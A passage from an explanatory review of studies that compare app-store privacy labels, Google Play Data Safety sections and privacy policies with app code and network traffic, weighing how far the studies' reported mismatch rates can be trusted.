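The individual figure can also mislead because many apps neither collect nor disclose rare categories such as calendar data, and each such case counts as an agreement. Khatun and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.31 for data collection and 0.16 for sharing data with other companies.

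The lower score for sharing may partly reflect Google's rules. Developers don't have to declare data that goes to a "service provider", such as a hosting company that processes it only on their behalf, but their privacy policies may well mention this sharing. Policies are also often vague about sharing. When a policy said only that the company might share "your information", the researchers counted every collected category as shared in their reference annotations. Sharing was still less consistent than collection when they tried other ways of handling such statements.

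The 53% from Silva and colleagues looks much more favorable, but it is weak evidence that Google's disclosures are more consistent than Apple's because it is hard to interpret. They present it in their abstract as a result for 7,770 games, but it comes from the 3,400 pairs of policies and games, of which 46.7% matched perfectly. The 46.7% conflicts with the 23.75% average they report earlier in the paper. If 46.7% of the games had declared everything in their policies, the average could not be below 46.7%, unless the researchers left some games out of it. If the average covers all the games, at least 76% of them must have omitted something. Silva and colleagues do not explain the difference.

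### Evidence from Android code and network traffic

Silva and colleagues also searched the code of about 5,000 games for permission requests and calls to functions that access personal data. Policies disclosed 66.8% of the potential accesses to sensitive data such as location and financial information, while Data Safety sections disclosed only 36.4%. This suggests that many of the omissions from the Data Safety sections are real. But the policies also listed many data types that the researchers found no sign of in the code, as one would expect if lawyers had drafted them broadly.

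The analysis shows what data a game could access, whether or not the game sends it to anyone. By this measure, 98.3% of games could access location. That seems high for games, and the figure may include library code that never runs.

Sadeh coauthored *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, which appeared in July 2026. The study covers only Android apps, so it adds no results for Apple's labels. It still helps explain the mismatches, because the researchers also recorded what the apps sent over the internet. They ran each app for five minutes, first leaving it idle and then simulating random taps.

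Of the apps with both a Data Safety section and a privacy policy, 52.4% omitted something from the section that was in the policy. Only 7.7% of the apps with a Data Safety section sent data that the section did not declare. Broad policies could account for much of this difference, and the researchers noted that the linked policy often covers a company's whole service, including its website. The short test could also account for some of it. Random taps do not create an account or enter a name and address, so the researchers could not observe much of the data that people provide themselves.

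In this test, 22.5% of policies failed to disclose something the app sent, a higher rate than for Data Safety sections. Most of the policies' omissions involved technical details such as the phone's model, which the researchers did not check against the Data Safety sections. For device identifiers, which they checked against both, the omission rate was 4.8% for policies and 7.2% for Data Safety sections.

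## Comparing labels between stores and with what apps do

Many apps are available in both Apple's App Store and Google Play, and their developers have to describe the data collection separately for each store. Both descriptions are answers to a form, so a researcher can compare them without a classifier and without having to account for how broadly a lawyer drafted them. Sadeh's group did this in 2023, the same year as ATLAS. *Comparing Privacy Label Disclosures of Apps Published in both the App Store*, by Rodriguez, Jain and colleagues, checked whether developers gave both stores the same answers.

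### The same app in two stores

The researchers picked about 35,000 iPhone apps at random, searched Google Play for each app's name and took the first result. This gave them almost 11,000 candidate pairs. To remove false matches, they used a program to compare the two logos and then kept only pairs whose privacy policies were identical. That left 1,423 pairs, of which 822 had labels in both stores. The strict matching makes it unlikely that they paired two different apps, but apps that use the same policy word for word in both stores may not be typical of either store.

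Apple's and Google's forms ask different questions, so the researchers could compare only part of the answers. They left out purposes, because Google's "Advertising or marketing" corresponds to two of Apple's purposes. They also left out Apple's tracking category, which covers only some of what Google calls sharing. For data collection, they matched these data types:

| Apple's privacy label | Google's Data Safety section |
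|---|---|
| Name, Email Address, Phone Number, Physical Address | The same four |
| Precise Location, Coarse Location | Precise location, Approximate location |
| User ID, Device ID | User IDs, Device or other IDs |
| Health, Fitness | Health info, Fitness info |
| Sensitive Info | Race and ethnicity; Political or religious beliefs; Sexual orientation |
| Other User Contact Info | Other info |

The last two rows are not one-to-one matches, although the paper calls them that. Apple's "Sensitive Info" also includes disability, pregnancy and biometric data, which fall outside the three Google types. Google's "Other info" includes dates of birth and gender identity, which are not contact details. An honest developer could therefore tick one box without ticking its supposed counterpart.

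Of the 822 apps, 66.5% had labels that differed between the two stores on at least one data type. Among the 503 apps that declared collecting personal data in both stores, only 16 (3.2%) had labels that matched completely. These figures imply that about 259 of the roughly 275 apps with fully matching labels declared none of the compared data types in either store.

### Different rules, different behavior or a wrong label

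Differences between the stores' definitions could explain some of the disagreement. The clearest case is data that users provide optionally, for example on a feedback form. Apple lets developers leave such data off the label under certain conditions. Google's instructions to developers have no such exemption, so they must declare the data but can mark it as optional. If an app lists email addresses only in Google's Data Safety section, both labels may therefore be correct.

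The stores' different definitions do not explain the results for location. The number of apps declaring precise location was 54% higher on iOS, while the number declaring approximate location was 36% higher on Android. Apple counts a position rounded to two decimal places as coarse. Such a position places the user within an area of at most about 1.2 square kilometers, and Google counts any area smaller than 3 square kilometers as precise. Because Google's definition of "precise" is broader, one would expect more apps to declare precise location on Android, but the researchers found the opposite.

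Rodriguez and colleagues misstate one of Google's rules, at least as it appears in Google's current instructions. They write that Android developers need not declare data that the app sends over an encrypted connection, which would excuse many omissions. Google exempts only data with end-to-end encryption, which nobody except the sender and the recipient can read, including the developer. A private message to a friend can qualify, but data sent over an ordinary encrypted connection to the developer's server does not, because the developer can read it. Google also asks separately whether the app encrypts the data it collects in transit, which would make little sense if such data were exempt. The error makes Google's rules look much looser than they are, but it does not affect the 66.5%, because the researchers compared what developers had declared.

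The two versions of an app may also behave differently. They can use different SDKs, and a single broad policy can cover both. The researchers looked by hand at apps that declared health data in only one store, and two of their examples make this explanation less convincing:

- **Forever GoFit** declared health data on iOS but not on Android. In both stores, its description offered to record and analyze the user's sleep and heart rate, with the same screenshots.
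- **VitalFlo Health** declared health data on Android but not on iOS. It tracks lung function and symptoms and syncs them with the user's doctor, again with the same description in both stores.

VitalFlo Health is the stronger example because syncing with a doctor sends data off the phone, so its iOS label looks wrong unless one of Apple's narrow exceptions applies. Forever GoFit could conceivably store heart rates only on the phone in its Android version and upload them in its iPhone version, though that would be an odd design.

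Wrong labels probably explain much of the disagreement, but the comparison cannot show how much, or which store has the better information. Google's review does not settle these questions either, since, as Google tells developers, it "is not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of their declarations.

### What the Android code showed

The researchers managed to download 560 of the 822 Android apps and examined their code. Of these, 248 (44.3%) requested permission to use the phone's location but did not declare location in the Data Safety section. The researchers found code that reads the location in 54 apps, none of which declared it.

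This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with MAPS, code that reads data on the phone does not prove that the app sends the data anywhere. Google explains to users that an app's permissions and its Data Safety section can differ for this reason. Data that the app does send may also be exempt. For example, if a weather app sends the user's location to a server that keeps it in memory only long enough to return the forecast, the location doesn't appear in the Data Safety section.

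It is also odd that none of the 54 apps declared location, since some Android apps in the study did declare it and presumably read it. The researchers acknowledged that their tool for reconstructing an app's code sometimes fails, so the scan may have missed many apps, including some that read location and declared it.

### Recording what iPhone apps send

To see what data a phone sends, researchers route its internet connection through a computer that decrypts and records the traffic. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, did this for 1,687 top-ranked iPhone apps in 22 categories, using an account for the German App Store. They put recognizable data on the phone, such as an invented device name, then gave each app every permission, opened it and left it untouched for one minute.

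At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels did not declare. Most of the undeclared data were not very sensitive. The planted item that apps sent most often was the phone's operating system version, which the researchers thought developers should declare as diagnostic data. According to the paper's charts, only about 35 labeled apps sent the user's location without declaring it.

The field for Apple's advertising identifier was sent by 282 apps, perhaps including some of the 276, and 70 of these did not declare that identifiers were used for tracking. In the test, the field contained only zeros and identified nobody, because iOS blanks it unless the user agrees to tracking. Its presence still showed that the app was built to send the identifier. Facebook received the field most often, and the researchers suspected that many developers had included Facebook's SDK without realizing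 what it sends.

*Lalaine*, a 2023 study by Xiao, Li and colleagues, found a much higher rate. They tested 5,102 iPhone apps and judged 3,423 of the labels (67%) inconsistent with what the apps did. Their system, also called Lalaine, tapped and swiped through each app for three minutes while recording the data the app obtained from iOS functions, such as a device identifier or a location. It looked for the same values in the app's network traffic. It also searched the traffic for 197 keywords, such as "blood_type", to find data that do not come from iOS.

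Lalaine checked purposes as well. If an app declared Device ID for app functionality but appeared to send it to an advertising company, the researchers counted the label as inconsistent. They sorted the problems into three overlapping groups:

| Problem | Apps |
|---|---|
| The label omits a data type that the app sends | 3,281 |
| The label gives a purpose that does not match the observed ones | 1,628 |
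| The label gives some of the observed purposes but not all | 677 |

Network traffic doesn't show why a company collects data, so Lalaine has to infer the purpose from clues such as where the data go. The first row is therefore the most reliable.

### Why one study found 16% and the other 67%

The stricter definition accounts for little of the gap. Excluding the purpose errors would reduce Lalaine's total only from 3,423 apps to 3,281, or 64%.

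The choice of denominator matters more. Of the apps that Koch and colleagues tested, 641 had no label, and the researchers had no label information for another 30. The 276 apps that contradicted their labels make up 27% of the remaining 1,016 or so.

The way Xiao and colleagues chose their apps raised the rate of omissions they found. They began with 366,685 apps but tested only a sample of those whose code called a relevant iOS function or whose label and policy disagreed. About 47% of the apps met neither condition. If all of these had correct labels, and the tested apps were typical of the others that met a condition, about 34% of the labels in the whole collection would have omitted something. That estimate is low, since some of the excluded labels must be wrong too, but it is much closer to 27% than their headline rate is.

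The tests also differed in what they could detect. Koch and colleagues looked for 18 planted items and found only five in the traffic, while Lalaine could recognize many more kinds of data, including device identifiers that apps send routinely. Xiao and colleagues criticized the one-minute test for missing data that an app sends only after someone starts using it. Their own automated test also had gaps, reaching only 61% of the server addresses that were reached when they used 100 apps by hand for up to three minutes each.

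Both figures can be right. The 16% is a minimum for popular apps run without user interaction, calculated with unlabeled apps included in the total. The 67% applies to apps that the researchers already had some reason to suspect. Neither figure estimates the share of wrong labels in the App Store.

### Testing apps whose documents disagree

Ali and colleagues examined the network traffic of apps whose label and policy disagreed about tracking or advertising. They chose 24 apps that disclosed data collection for advertising in the policy but not on the label. They also chose 15 that declared tracking on the label but where their system had found no mention of it in the policy. The paper gives the total as 39 in one place and 30 in others, but the two groups add up to 39.

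The researchers opened each app, recorded which internet domains it contacted before they closed it, and compared those domains with public lists of trackers. The apps contacted many trackers, most often those of Facebook and Google. This makes it plausible that some labels omitted tracking, but contacting a tracker doesn't show what data the app sent or whether the use of that data meets Apple's definition of tracking. The researchers called the test exploratory and did not consider the apps representative.

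The 15 apps with the opposite mismatch are a useful check on the automated reading of policies. McDonald's put its policy behind another link, BrainBoom presented part of its policy as images, and JCPenney's App Store link was wrong or broken. In such cases, the system may report that a policy omits something when it has not read the relevant text.

### The Vision Pro study

The newest test covers apps for the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that displays apps in the space around the user. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) mounted the headset on a mannequin head, controlled it with a device that imitates a Bluetooth mouse, and used small motors to press the headset's buttons. Their system explored each of 324 free apps for up to 20 minutes.

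They found that 188 apps (58%) sent data that at least one of the app's privacy documents failed to disclose properly. Only 247 apps sent any traffic, so this is 76% of the apps that could have failed. The researchers checked the privacy policy, the privacy label and, where there was one, the privacy manifest, a file inside the app that describes its data practices for Apple's automated checks. An app with a perfect label could still be among the 188, so the 58% is not directly comparable with Lalaine's 67%. Labels accounted for 1,785 of the 3,452 violations, slightly more than half.

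The app AirLauncher was labeled Data Not Collected but sent nine kinds of data, including a device identifier, to RevenueCat, a company that manages subscriptions for app developers. Most of the undisclosed traffic in the study went to outside companies like RevenueCat. Only 46 violations involved data categories specific to the Vision Pro headset, and none of these included raw sensor measurements such as eye or hand movements.

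The study also suggests how much a test without interaction misses. On a separate set of 50 apps, automated exploration produced 1,276 distinct network requests, compared with 405 when the researchers left the same apps open and untouched for the same length of time. Headset apps may differ from iPhone apps, but the result supports the criticism of the one-minute test.

The researchers reported their findings to Apple, which reproduced them, and to the developers of 119 apps. Only ten developers replied. The developer of Alpenglow, a sunset forecasting app, added User ID to its label but disputed another finding, arguing that a token used to measure advertising was not a device identifier. Five developers thought their labels already covered the data. Some of these disputes are hard to settle because the system often infers a data type from the name of a field in the traffic. Its word list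 has "token" as a synonym for "password", although apps mostly use tokens to keep users logged in.

### What traffic can and cannot settle

A recording of an app's network traffic can prove that a particular value left the device and show which server received it. Policies and labels can't, because both are the developer's own account. If a planted location appears in the traffic of an app labeled Data Not Collected, a broadly written policy or a classifier error can't explain the mismatch.

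Seeing an app send data still may not prove that its label is wrong. Apple's rules don't count data as collected if a server discards them immediately, and nobody can see from the phone what a server keeps. Koch and colleagues acknowledged that this gives developers a plausible defense, although they considered transmission a strong sign of further use. The defense is more believable for a weather app that sends a location than for an analytics company that receives a device identifier, since analytics usually depends on keeping records.

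Traffic also doesn't show whether a company links data to a user's identity. Xiao and colleagues give the example of Apple's Contacts and News apps. Both collect a device identifier, but only the News label lists it as linked to the user. The linking happens on Apple's servers, so the researchers did not try to check that part of any label.

Tests are also much better at finding omissions than needless declarations. If a label declares Phone Number and no phone number appears in three minutes of traffic, the label may still be right, because the test probably never created an account. For the mismatches that ATLAS found, a recording can sometimes confirm that a label or policy leaves out a data type, but the absence of that data from the recording cannot show that either document is correct.
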